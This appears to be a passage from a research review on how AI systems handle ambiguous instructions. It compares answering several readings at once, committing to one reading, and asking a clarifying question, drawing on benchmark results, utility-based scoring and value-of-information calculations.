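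The mix of training requests affects how readily the model lists several readings. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous requests in the training data until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without this step, full coverage (every right answer found) fell from 74.1 to 9.2 per cent on the ambiguous questions in *AMBROSIA*, while precision rose from 77.5 to 85.0 per cent.

The table shows the main results, in per cent. Abg-CoQA (2021) consists of questions about a passage, asked in the course of a conversation.

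| Test | Recall (ambiguous) | Precision (ambiguous) | Full coverage (ambiguous) | Precision (clear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AMBROSIA* | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| Abg-CoQA | 78.1 | 53.5 | 61.0 | 40.7 |

When the same small model was only prompted to list readings, not trained to, its full coverage on *AMBROSIA* was 3.8 per cent. A model of the same family with 235 billion parameters reached 18.3 per cent, and GPT-5.4 reached 16.0 per cent at the highest reasoning effort tested, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. IntentRL had trained on questions from the same benchmark, which probably accounts for much of its lead. On AmbiQT, another SQL benchmark but one it hadn't trained on, IntentRL's full coverage was 49.1 per cent against 38.2 per cent for the 235-billion-parameter model, a lead of 11 points compared with 56 on *AMBROSIA*.

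The weakest result is the 40.7 per cent precision on clear questions in Abg-CoQA, which means that most of the model's answers to these questions were wrong or irrelevant. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety matters, giving extra readings is better than silently committing to one that may be wrong. That is a good argument for ambiguous requests, but 932 of the 1,055 test questions in Abg-CoQA are clear, so users would mostly get extra readings on questions where they can't help.

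The labels are fairly reliable. Three annotators checked 172 pairs of readings and answers and judged that the reading fitted its answer in about nine out of ten. But writing labels doesn't seem to help the model find readings, since a version trained to give only answers had nearly the same full coverage, at 71.8 per cent on *AMBROSIA* and 61.8 per cent on Abg-CoQA.

### Answering each reading separately

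Xu and colleagues get several readings from existing models without further training. Their method, Decide-Then-Answer, first uses one call to the model to check whether the request leaves a choice open. If it does, the model writes out each reading as a complete request, up to a limit of four, and then writes a query for each in a separate call. The system runs the queries, discards any that fail and shows identical results only once. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives. A clear request takes two calls and gets one answer.

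The test used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on new questions from *AMBROSIA* and 111 randomly selected sets from SpecBridge. Compared with giving a single answer, Decide-Then-Answer increased the share of ambiguous requests for which the response covered every reading by 29 percentage points on *AMBROSIA* and 63 points on SpecBridge, without losing precision on clear requests. A single answer can't contain both readings, so it always scores zero on SpecBridge, which makes the 63-point gain less impressive.

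An ordinary prompt that asks for all readings in one call is a better comparison. The table shows how many ambiguous requests got a response with every reading.

| Model and test | Ordinary prompt | Decide-Then-Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, *AMBROSIA* (of 90) | 26 | 32 |
| Sol, *AMBROSIA* (of 90) | 18 | 37 |
| Sonnet, SpecBridge (of 111) | 64 | 78 |
| Sol, SpecBridge (of 111) | 47 | 62 |

This is a gain of 7 to 21 percentage points, and precision on clear requests also improved in all four cases. But both models missed at least one reading on more than half of the ambiguous *AMBROSIA* questions.

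Much of the benefit comes from first deciding whether a request is ambiguous. An older method skips this step and lists readings for every request. On the ambiguous *AMBROSIA* questions, it found every reading more often, by 8 percentage points, but it was 19 points less precise on the clear ones and used nearly three times as many calls.

The system also has to handle the user's reply when she picks an alternative. Many existing systems rewrite the whole request to include her choice. Xu and colleagues instead keep her original words and add a clause, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration." With the added clause, models computed the chosen reading correctly 81 per cent of the time, 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points more than with the rewrites. The rewrites usually preserved the choice but lost something else, such as a formula or a column.

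### Whether listing works better than asking

Saparina and Lapata claim that answering several readings in one response can be more effective than asking a clarifying question. On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL's answers had an average similarity of 83.0 per cent to the reference answers, compared with 75.1 per cent for ACT, a system trained to ask. But ACT was built on Zephyr 7B, a model from 2023, while IntentRL used a Qwen3 model from 2025, so IntentRL may have scored higher because its underlying model was better at answering questions. Similarity is also an indirect measure of correctness, since an answer can be worded like the right one and still be wrong.

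A fairer test in the paper's appendix uses the same IntentRL model for both approaches. In the asking version, IntentRL finds the readings and writes a clarifying question, a larger model simulates every reply a user might give, and IntentRL answers each reply. Listing still had higher full coverage than asking, at 61.0 against 55.3 per cent on Abg-CoQA and 74.1 against 63.4 per cent on AMBROSIA.

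These results also understate what asking can do. IntentRL had been trained to list but not to ask, and some of its questions were about the wrong point. In other cases, the simulated user left out a possible reply. A real user needs an answer only to her own reading, so recall is a better measure than full coverage. If all readings are equally likely, recall is the chance that she receives the answer she wanted. On recall, listing leads by 5 points on Abg-CoQA (78.1 against 73.1 per cent) and 6 on *AMBROSIA* (82.4 against 76.2 per cent), but the user still has to pick out her answer from the list.

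Xu and colleagues counted how often a simulated user had to write another message. The user had one reading in mind and stated it if the first response didn't contain the right answer. On *AMBROSIA* questions, with one in five ambiguous, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 fewer user messages per 100 requests than asking, and 15 fewer than giving a single answer. On SpecBridge requests, it needed 41 fewer than asking and 22 fewer than giving a single answer.

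The saving of 35 messages partly reflects poor decisions about when to ask. Only 20 of every 100 requests were ambiguous, and each clarifying question adds one user message, so at least 15 of the 35 must come from questions about clear requests. An assistant that recognised ambiguity more accurately would ask fewer of these questions, and the saving would shrink. The simulation also favoured listing because the user recognised her answer every time and reading the others took her no effort.

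### The tradeoff between missing readings and adding them

Any method for finding readings needs a standard for dropping implausible ones. A strict standard loses some readings that users mean, while a loose one lets in readings that nobody means. Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Ambiguity*, measured this tradeoff with a system called AIR. One copy of a language model proposes the most likely reading of a request. A second copy receives that reading, looks for a different one, and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 that the alternative is valid. It repeats this until it finds nothing new or there are five readings. AIR then turns each reading into SQL, runs the queries and removes readings that return the same results as another.

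The last step produces both a list and a question. For "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", AIR's output reported two results if the price applied to both and six if it applied only to the wellness programs, followed by a question about which reading the user meant.

AIR discards alternatives whose confidence falls below a threshold. The table shows its scores on *AMBROSIA* at four thresholds, using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

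| Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 | 0.705 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.707 |
| 0.75 | 0.817 | 0.759 |
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.862 |

At a threshold of 0, AIR keeps every alternative, and at 1 it gives a single answer. Increasing the threshold from 0 to 0.75 raises precision by 5 points and lowers recall by only 1, so the alternatives it removes are mostly bad. Increasing it from 0.75 to 1 raises precision by another 10 points but lowers recall by nearly 10. A threshold around 0.75 therefore looks sensible, although it would need checking on new questions because the curve appears to come from the same questions as the main results.

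The scores seem to be averages over all 440 test questions, of which 309 are clear. That would explain why recall is still 0.722 when AIR gives only one answer. On the ambiguous questions alone, recall would fall much more.

Yin and colleagues recommend a lower threshold when missing an ambiguity is the worse mistake. A missed reading may give the user a wrong answer without warning, while an unnecessary alternative adds one more exchange. But on this curve, lowering the threshold below 0.5 raises recall by less than 1 point. The readings AIR still misses are mostly ones it never proposed. For example, a question about the "experience" needed for a job was ambiguous because the database had separate columns for minimum and preferred years, and AIR found only the minimum.

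Yin and colleagues also ran IntentRL on the same questions. Its recall was higher than AIR's (0.854 against 0.818), but it returned five queries per question, of which only three on average gave different results. AIR returned 1.76 on average. IntentRL gave more distinct results than the reference on 76 per cent of questions, compared with 33 per cent for AIR. AIR produced exactly the right set of results on 216 of the 440 questions, and IntentRL did so on 89.

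Saparina and Lapata report a precision of 74.7 per cent for clear questions, which is hard to reconcile with five queries per question. If each repeat counted as an error, precision could be at most 20 per cent. They probably counted repeated right answers as correct, unless the two teams ran the model differently. Saparina and Lapata acknowledge the repeats and suggest removing them by comparing results, as AIR and Decide-Then-Answer do.

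### How many readings to list

AIR's threshold applies to the model's confidence that a reading is valid, not to the probability that the user meant it. "The last 90 days" is certainly a valid reading of "last quarter", but only one manager in ten means it. The assistant needs the probability that the user meant each reading to decide how long a list should be.

Search engines face the same problem. Someone who searches for "jaguar" may want the animal or the car, and a first page that contains only cars is useless to everyone who wanted the animal. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, proposed choosing the set of results that gives the average user the best chance of finding at least one that is useful. If p(i) is the probability that the user meant reading i, and q(d, i) is the probability that result d satisfies someone who did, this chance is

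the sum, over all readings i, of p(i) × (1 − the product, over all results d in the set, of (1 − q(d, i)))

The product is the probability that every result fails a user who meant reading i. Finding the best set can take too long when there are many results, so they used a *greedy rule*, which repeatedly adds the result that raises the total most, given those already chosen, until the page is full.

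Suppose the assistant calculates each of the sales manager's figures correctly nine times in ten. Answering for the calendar quarter then adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the chance that she finds a right answer, the fiscal quarter adds 0.27 and the last 90 days add 0.09. A second independent attempt at the calendar quarter would help only if the first had failed, so it would add 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054. Under the rule, the assistant therefore answers all three readings before it tries the first again.

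A search page has a fixed length, but an assistant has to decide when to stop. It can set a penalty for each extra line, measured as a fraction of the value of a right answer, and stop when the next line would add less than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, the assistant lists all three figures, while a penalty of 0.15 leaves only the calendar and fiscal quarters and drops the last 90 days. The right penalty depends on the reader and the device, which the next section covers. If missing one reading would be especially harmful, as with the report to the bank, the assistant should multiply that reading's gain by the loss it would prevent.

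When each answer fits only one reading, the greedy rule gives the best possible list of any given length, but it can do worse when answers cover several readings. Suppose a manager asks for "the regional report" and may mean north (0.3), south (0.2), east (0.3) or west (0.2). The assistant can attach two of three existing files. One covers north and south, another east and west, and the third north and east. The greedy rule first picks the north and east file, which has a total probability of 0.6. Either remaining file then adds only 0.2, for a total of 0.8, whereas attaching those two files together would have covered all four regions, for a total of 1. For problems of this kind, the greedy choice always achieves at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best possible total.

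The rule needs accurate probabilities to work well. CircleClar doesn't estimate them, and AIR's confidence scores measure something else, so an assistant would need records of what users in similar situations turned out to mean.

### When a list doesn't work

A list becomes impractical when an instruction has many readings. About 7 per cent of AmbigQA questions have more than five, and one has 41. Saparina and Lapata limit their lists to five and suggest clarifying questions for requests with more.

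Readings also multiply when a request leaves several choices open. If "sales" could mean orders or payments, and the company could mean one brand or the whole group, the manager's three possible periods combine with these to give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 readings. The SpecBridge tests vary only one choice at a time, so they don't show how well listing works when several are open. One solution is to list the readings for the choice that matters most and state an assumption for each of the others.

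When an instruction asks for an action, an assistant often can't carry out every reading. If a user says "Move my meeting with Sam to Friday" and has meetings with two people called Sam, moving both is wrong whichever one she meant. The assistant can list the two moves and let her choose, but it is then asking a clarifying question. Sometimes it can do the work for each reading and delay only the final step. For example, a coding agent could make two versions of a change in separate copies of a project and show the user both. This takes more computing time, and it is safe only if neither version affects anything outside its copy.

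A list can also fail when a program reads it. Saparina and Lapata point out that labelled pairs are easy for software to parse, and that an agent could use them to pursue several readings at once. But this only helps if the software is designed to handle more than one answer. A script that needs one sales figure may stop with an error when it receives three. If it takes the first figure and ignores the rest, it silently uses whichever reading the assistant happened to list first.

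## What over-hedging costs users

Every answer that an assistant adds to a list helps the users who meant that reading and gives everyone else another line to read past. Let p be the probability that the user meant the added reading, V the value to her of finding the right answer there, and c the cost of reading past the line. The line is worth adding only if

p × V > c

and adding it when this fails is over-hedging. Suppose a right answer saves the sales manager 60 seconds and an extra line takes her 3 seconds, which matches the penalty of 0.05 used earlier. A reading with a probability of 0.02 would be worth only 1.2 seconds, so the assistant should leave it out.

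V also depends on whether the user would notice that her answer is missing. If she would, she loses only the time it takes to ask again, so a longer list is easier to justify when she wouldn't notice.

A general qualification, such as "I may have misread this", is worth including if the errors it helps users catch matter more than the correct answers it makes them doubt.

### Time to read and choose

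Giving a figure for each reading takes one line, but many answers are longer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an assistant's advice on everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Those who got the advice without clarifying questions took about 81 seconds on average to review three paragraphs. At that rate, reviewing separate advice for each of three readings would take about four minutes, though this is only a rough estimate because the experiment didn't test lists. A full list can also have more than three readings. In the AmbigQA sample used in *Knowing but Not Showing*, 575 ambiguous questions had 2,460 annotated readings, or about 4.3 each.

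The order of the list also affects how much users read. If the manager reads from the top and stops at her own figure, she reads past 0.5 other lines on average when the most probable interpretation comes first (0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2), and 1.5 when the order is reversed. An unlikely interpretation at the end adds no reading for users who have already stopped, provided they can tell that they have found the right line.

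Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, measured how well people choose from lists of possible answers by asking 600 people to label photographs from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw either no suggestions, a model's top suggestion, its top ten, or a set whose size varied so that it would contain the right label about 95 per cent of the time. On hard photographs of the kind the model was trained on, people were right 74.2 per cent of the time with the smaller sets, which averaged 8 labels, and 52.8 per cent with the larger ones, which averaged 51.5. Nine out of ten sets of either size contained the right label. Some of the drop may come from the photographs, since the model produced larger sets for those that were harder for it to label. But when people with a set chose wrongly on the kinds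 of photograph the model was trained on, their set contained the right label 60 per cent of the time.

The sales manager's task is much easier than that of these participants, who didn't know the right answer. She knows which quarter she meant and only has to find it, and three labelled lines are far fewer than 51 labels. There is also evidence that suggestions can help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that sets of suggestions made people more accurate on every task and had no consistent effect on how long they took. The gain was largest when the set contained a single answer. Short lists are therefore probably a small burden on users, but long ones could be a substantial one.

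### False alarms on clear instructions

When an instruction is clear, the probability that the user meant anything else is close to zero, so extra readings have drawbacks and almost no benefit. Part of the image-labelling experiment shows that extra options can lower accuracy. Some photographs had added blur, snow or frost but were still easy for the model, and for these its top suggestion was always right. People chose the right label 89.6 per cent of the time when they saw only that suggestion, 85.7 per cent when they saw ten suggestions and 79.5 per cent when they saw a set, although the right label was always shown. The sets came without the probabilities that accompanied the other suggestions, which may explain part of the difference.

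False alarms add up because clear instructions are usually more common than ambiguous ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 instructions are ambiguous, and an assistant lists several readings for 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones and 30 per cent of the clear ones. It produces 16 useful lists and 24 unnecessary ones. This is why IntentRL's precision of 40.7 per cent on clear questions in one test is a serious weakness.

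Some published evidence that over-hedging hurts users comes only from simulations. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, count three "dissatisfaction signals": incorrect assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. When they told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, incorrect assumptions fell on all three of their benchmarks, but the scores for repeated and irrelevant questions rose from nearly zero to averages of 0.97 and 1.05 per conversation. The simulated user was a program that could reply only from a fixed list of preferences, and Dutta and colleagues say they weren't trying to imitate real users faithfully. Their counts measure how often a model does something that might annoy people, but not how much it annoys them.

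### Lost trust in right answers

A hedge can also make users reject a correct answer. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a puzzle. A person, the Helper, sees a target pattern and tells an AI model, the Worker, which of 24 similar pieces to place. An instruction such as "the pink piece" may fit several, and the Helper can't see which one the Worker picked.

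The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in the United Kingdom. Participants took the Helper's role and said whether they would accept each placement, undo it, ask the Worker to check it or give a more specific instruction. Each person saw one of five versions. The Worker had chosen the right piece on only about 36 per cent of the turns. The table shows how often participants accepted the Worker's placements.

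| What participants saw | Wrong placements accepted | Correct placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong turns | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 50.2% | 60.1% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 30.1% | 64.8% |

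With the original message, participants accepted wrong placements as readily as correct ones. Describing the piece helped them catch errors and hardly affected their trust in correct placements. Much like a declared choice, the description tells the user what the assistant took her to mean without expressing doubt.

For the third version, the researchers used the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong turns and none of the correct ones. On the hedged turns, acceptance fell from 59 per cent with the description alone to 34 per cent. A real assistant can't place hedges this way because it doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. The fourth version therefore hedged whenever the model's own estimate of which piece the Helper meant was spread widely enough across the pieces. Of these hedges, 69 per cent fell on wrong turns, but the Worker was wrong so often that hedging at random would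 have achieved about 64 per cent.

On the correct turns that the model wrongly flagged, acceptance fell from 87 to 49 per cent. There were only 13 such turns, and Poelitz and colleagues didn't test the drop for significance. On the 29 wrong turns that the model flagged, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 per cent, but this drop wasn't statistically significant. Acceptance of the errors it missed rose slightly, from 56 to 62 per cent, perhaps because participants took the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

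If these estimates are accurate, someone who judged all 42 flagged turns would accept about five fewer wrong placements (29 × 0.16) and about five fewer correct ones (13 × 0.38). The hedges would then be worth having only if accepting an error does more harm than needlessly questioning a right answer. That is likely for a report to a bank but less likely for a puzzle. The result might differ in live use, since the participants judged recordings and their choices had no consequences.

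These hedges all express doubt without listing other readings. A labelled list might damage trust less because it shows the user exactly what is uncertain and lets her confirm her own reading. The experiment didn't test such lists, so its percentages shouldn't be applied directly to them.

Expressing doubt may not make people check more carefully. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people spent less time on search answers when highlighting showed how uncertain the text was, and much less when all the highlighting indicated high uncertainty. They may have dismissed those answers instead of examining them.

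### Answers for voice and for programs

Someone listening to a list has to wait for the item she wants, while a reader can skip to it. At 150 words a minute, a labelled figure of ten words takes four seconds, so a user who wants the third figure waits eight seconds before it begins. She may also have to remember the earlier figures in case none of the later ones fits better. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) cites a finding that clarifying questions can improve the experience on interfaces with "limited bandwidth". This supports the concern about long spoken replies, but it doesn't measure how much time or effort listening to a list takes.

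If the reply goes to a program that accepts one number, reading time doesn't matter, but the extra lines are useless and may make the program reject the whole reply, including the right answer.

### How to price a hedge

The rule at the start of this section needs a penalty for each extra line. Another approach, from research on set-valued classifiers, gives the whole list a score that falls as the list gets longer. These classifiers may return several possible classes instead of one. In *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012) proposed a score that combines an objective measure of performance with the user's dislike of variable results.

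Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá set out the reasoning in their 2011 conference paper, *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*. They treat the classifier as a gambler who can bet on only one class and wins 1 if the bet is right. A classifier that returns k classes must therefore pick one of them. If the right class is among them and it picks at random, it wins with probability 1/k, whichever class is right. No other way of picking guarantees a higher probability. The basic score for a set of k classes is therefore z = 1/k if it contains the right one and 0 if it doesn't.

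This score gives the same average, 1/n, to a doctor who always lists all n possible diseases and a doctor who names one at random. But the first doctor scores 1/n every time, while the second usually scores 0 and occasionally 1. Zaffalon and colleagues argue that anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the first, so a correct set of k diseases should score more than 1/k.

How much more depends on the person. According to *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014), a correct set of two should be worth between 0.65 and 0.8 of a single right answer. Two common scores take their names from the ends of this range, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives their coefficients as typical choices:

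- u65 = 1.6z − 0.6z²
- u80 = 2.2z − 1.2z²

The score of a reply to the sales manager is the value of a correct set of that size multiplied by the probability that the reply includes the figure she meant. For a reply with two figures, z is 0.5, which u80 values at 0.8, and the probability is 0.9, so the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

| Reply | Probability it includes her figure | Score with z | Score with u65 | Score with u80 |
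|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarter only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Calendar and fiscal quarters | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.585 | 0.72 |
| All three readings | 1 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.6 |

Committing to one reading scores best under z and, narrowly, under u65. Under u80, listing two readings is best, and listing all three is no better than committing. Adding the second reading helps if a pair containing the right reading is worth more than two thirds (0.6 ÷ 0.9) as much as the right reading alone. The choice between committing and listing therefore depends on how strongly the manager dislikes risk, even though everyone agrees on the probabilities.

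Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, say that they know of no existing practical way to find out where a particular user stands. They put both scores into one formula:

u = (θ + (1 − θ)/k) ÷ k

Here θ measures how willing the user is to accept sets of answers. A value of 1.6 gives u65 and 2.2 gives u80, and the manager's break-even point for two readings is about 1.67. To estimate θ, they show the user the results of two systems and ask which she prefers. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, one system answers 80 with a single right answer and 20 with a wrong one. The other answers 65 with a single right answer, 20 with a pair that includes the right answer, and 15 wrongly. A user with θ = 2 would value the two systems equally. If she prefers the second, her θ is above 2, and the next comparison can narrow the range.

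The value 1/k fits a reader who can only pick from the set at random, such as a colleague who receives the list without knowing which quarter the manager wanted. The manager herself can pick out the right line. For her, a correct pair of labelled figures may be worth 0.95, since the only loss is the reading time. If so, even u80 is too low a score for the list.

The argument from risk also weakens when someone makes many small decisions. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with a trader, who cares about the day's total. Over many bets, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the advantage of a correct but vague answer over a random guess shrinks towards zero. A manager who requests dozens of minor figures a day has less reason to accept vague answers just to be certain that each one is correct.

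### Why recall alone rewards listing everything

Adding an answer can raise recall but never lower it, so listing everything is the safest strategy under a score based only on recall. If the assistant gives the manager seven figures, including one for each of her three possible readings, its recall is a perfect 1. The same reply scores only 0.29 under u80. Lopes de Souza and colleagues describe a classifier that is right on every example shown but returns sets too large to be informative.

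Adding precision to the score discourages wrong answers but not needlessly long lists of right ones. To shorten those lists, the score must also penalize either length or answers that this particular user didn't want.

Training can create the same incentive. The reward that Saparina and Lapata used for ambiguous requests did not encourage IntentRL to stop before its limit of five readings, which may partly explain its many duplicate queries.

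### When a wrong guess is dangerous

Saparina and Lapata argue that extra readings are the lesser harm when safety matters, and the rule p × V > c supports them up to a point. If an ordinary right answer is worth 1 and an extra line subtracts 0.05, as in the 60-second example, a reading is worth listing when its probability is above 5 per cent. If leaving it out risks a loss of 10, as with the report to the bank, the threshold drops to 0.5 per cent. Unlike the argument from risk, this one doesn't weaken over many requests, because the expected losses add up.

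The scores u65 and u80 can't represent this case because they give every wrong answer a value of 0. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* acknowledged in 2014 that there was no way to assess set-valued classifiers when some errors cost more than others. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) reports no known extension to other reward schemes that has all the desirable properties and is quick to compute.

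The argument justifies listing only the dangerous readings. The manager may be writing to her bank, which is a reason to include the fiscal quarter, but not the last 90 days, since a mistake over that reading would waste a minute of her time. The argument is strongest when the assistant's first guess is unreliable. On one group of hard, distorted photographs, the model's top suggestion was never right. People who saw only that suggestion labelled 16.9 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 45.1 per cent for those who saw sets of 30 labels on average.

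A list also protects the manager only if she picks the right line. With the costs from the bank example, picking a wrong line at random costs 10 if she meant the fiscal quarter and 1 otherwise, or 3.7 on average. Answering for the fiscal quarter had an expected cost of 0.7. Even ignoring the cost of reading it, the list would therefore be worse if she picked the wrong line more than 19 per cent of the time (0.7 ÷ 3.7). Someone choosing among three clear labels should do much better than that. Someone who is tired, listening to the reply or facing a dozen similar lines might not, and adding more interpretations for safety would then make the dangerous mistake more likely.

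## Asking a clarifying question first

A list leaves the sales manager to pick out her own figure, and she may pick the wrong one. With a clarifying question, she says which period she means before the assistant answers, so it can reply with a single figure. This takes four steps:

1. Decide whether a question is worth asking.
2. Choose one whose possible replies split the readings.
3. Update the probability of each reading after the reply.
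4. Give the answer that is now best, or ask again.

### What a question is worth

A reply is useful only if it can lead the assistant to a better answer. The net value of a question is therefore

expected value of the best answer after the reply − expected value of the best answer now − cost of asking

and the assistant should ask when this is above zero. The first term is an average over the replies the user might give, because the assistant has to decide before it hears one. The difference between the first two terms is the *value of information*.

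Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points to the manager, a wrong one is worth nothing, and asking her a question subtracts 25. If a right answer saves her 60 seconds, as assumed earlier, those 25 points equal 15 seconds of her time. Without asking, the assistant's best answer is the calendar figure, with an expected value of 60. If it asks which of the three periods she means, it can give the right figure whatever she replies, so the expected value rises to 100. Asking therefore gains 40 points, or 15 after subtracting the 25 for the question.

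A narrower question would be "Do you mean the calendar quarter?" She says yes with probability 0.6, and the answer is then worth 100. If she says no (probability 0.4), the probability that she means the fiscal quarter is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, so the best answer is the fiscal figure, with an expected value of 75. The expected value after the reply is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 90, so the question gains 30 points, or 5 after subtracting 25 for asking. After a "no", a second question could gain another 25 points, but asking it would also subtract 25.

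A clarifying question sorts the possible readings of the instruction into groups, and the assistant answers for the most likely reading in the group that the user's reply picks out. So the expected value after the reply is 100 times the sum of each group's highest probability.

| Question | Value after the reply | Gain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the three periods? | 100 | 40 | 15 |
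| Calendar quarter or not? | 90 | 30 | 5 |
| Fiscal quarter or not? | 90 | 30 | 5 |
| Last 90 days or not? | 70 | 10 | −15 |

A common alternative is to score questions by *information gain*, the amount by which the reply is expected to reduce uncertainty about which reading is meant. The calendar question scores higher than the fiscal one (0.97 bits against 0.88), although the two are equally useful to the manager.

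A clarifying question can raise the chance of a correct answer by at most the chance that the current best answer is wrong. If asking carries a penalty of 25 on a 100-point scale, even a perfect question isn't worth asking once the most likely reading has a probability above 0.75.

Higher stakes make a clarifying question more valuable, but not proportionally. If every mistake wastes a minute, giving the calendar figure has an expected loss of 24 seconds, so a perfect question is worth up to 24 seconds of the manager's time. In the bank example, one kind of mistake was ten times as bad, but a perfect question is worth at most 42 seconds, because the assistant could already limit the expected loss to that amount by answering for the fiscal quarter.

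### Asking when simulated replies disagree

The formula needs the probability of each reading, which a language model doesn't supply by default. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) use a method called INTENT-SIM to estimate how much the readings vary. The model writes a clarifying question, then generates ten replies to it in the role of the user. A second model groups replies that mean the same thing. INTENT-SIM calculates the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all the replies agree and rises as they spread across groups. The assistant asks about the requests with the highest entropy.

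For example, the model asked whether "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" meant awards won or nominations. In 80 per cent of the simulated replies, the user meant awards won.

A model's answers can vary because the user's meaning is unclear to it or because it lacks the facts. Asking the user a clarifying question helps only in the first case, which is why the method samples replies to such a question.

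Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM in six combinations of model and task, covering question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured how well each method separated requests where clarification would improve the response from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. INTENT-SIM had the best score in four of the six combinations, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. When GPT-3 answered questions, asking for clarification on the 30 per cent of requests with the highest entropy gave 49 per cent of the benefit of asking about all of them. A simpler method, based on how much the model's own answers varied, gave the same share.

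In the experiment, the benefit of asking also depended on how likely each reading was. When the intended meanings followed an estimate of what people usually mean, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on AmbigQA from 51.8 to 61.8 per cent. When every reading counted equally, accuracy rose more, from 22.7 to 40.8 per cent, because guessing worked much less well.

These gains may be overestimates, because GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and replies with access to the list of possible readings. Even then, two LLaMA-2 models translated less accurately with a clarification than without one. Apart from the burden of asking, a reply can't in theory make an assistant do worse, since the assistant can ignore it, but in practice a model may use the reply badly.

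### Estimating the value of a reply

Entropy doesn't show whether a reply would change the answer, or what it would cost the user to give one. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, estimate both with a method called REVOIR, which needs no extra training. In the version for question answering, a language model:

1. writes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation
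2. writes five possible questions and imagines the user's reply to each under every hypothesis
3. updates the hypotheses after each imagined reply, drafts an answer and scores it
4. asks the best question if its expected score, minus the cost, is higher than that of answering now.

The penalty depends on length. In the strictest setting, there is no penalty for assistant messages of up to 100 words or user messages of up to 50. Beyond those limits, the penalty rises steadily, and at twice the limit it equals the value of a perfect answer. Short questions therefore carry no penalty, unlike the one that loses the sales manager 25 points.

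Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions that lists the possible meanings of each. One language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, when the conversation ended with the assistant's first answer.

| Method | Questions asked | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
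| REVOIR, lowest word limits | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, highest word limits | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, lowest word limits | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, highest word limits | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Ask until entropy is low enough | 3.86 | 0.522 |
| ReAct (the model reasons, then asks or answers) | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| Majority vote of 20 ReAct attempts | 5.63 | 0.564 |
| Model that has seen the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

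By asking about two questions, REVOIR closed a third of the gap in score between answering directly and answering after seeing the right answer. It scored nearly the same as ReAct while asking half as many questions. The majority vote scored highest but processed about seven times as much text as REVOIR with the lowest limits. The information-gain method went on to ask nine questions with little benefit, because it kept reducing its uncertainty after its answers had stopped improving.

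REVOIR also asked less when the user could correct a wrong answer. With the lowest limits, its questions fell from 1.94 to 1.00, and the user made 1.25 corrections on average. This is sensible when corrections take little effort, because a correction gives the assistant the same information as a reply, and a right first answer saves the user a turn. ReAct asked more questions in this setting, 4.45 on average.

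In a second test, a simulated household assistant had to prepare meals for users with preferences it didn't know, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of those preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored around 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked, but only when REVOIR's prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, the two scored about the same, though REVOIR asked one eleventh as many questions.

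More reasoning didn't make models better at deciding when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, which adds to the earlier evidence that models rarely ask even when they recognise ambiguity.

One result favours listing answers over asking a question. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was allowed some reasoning, its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions. These answers tended to cover several readings. For example, when asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the model named the actors in five versions of the story. However, the scoring didn't penalise length, so it rewarded long lists much as a score based on recall alone would.

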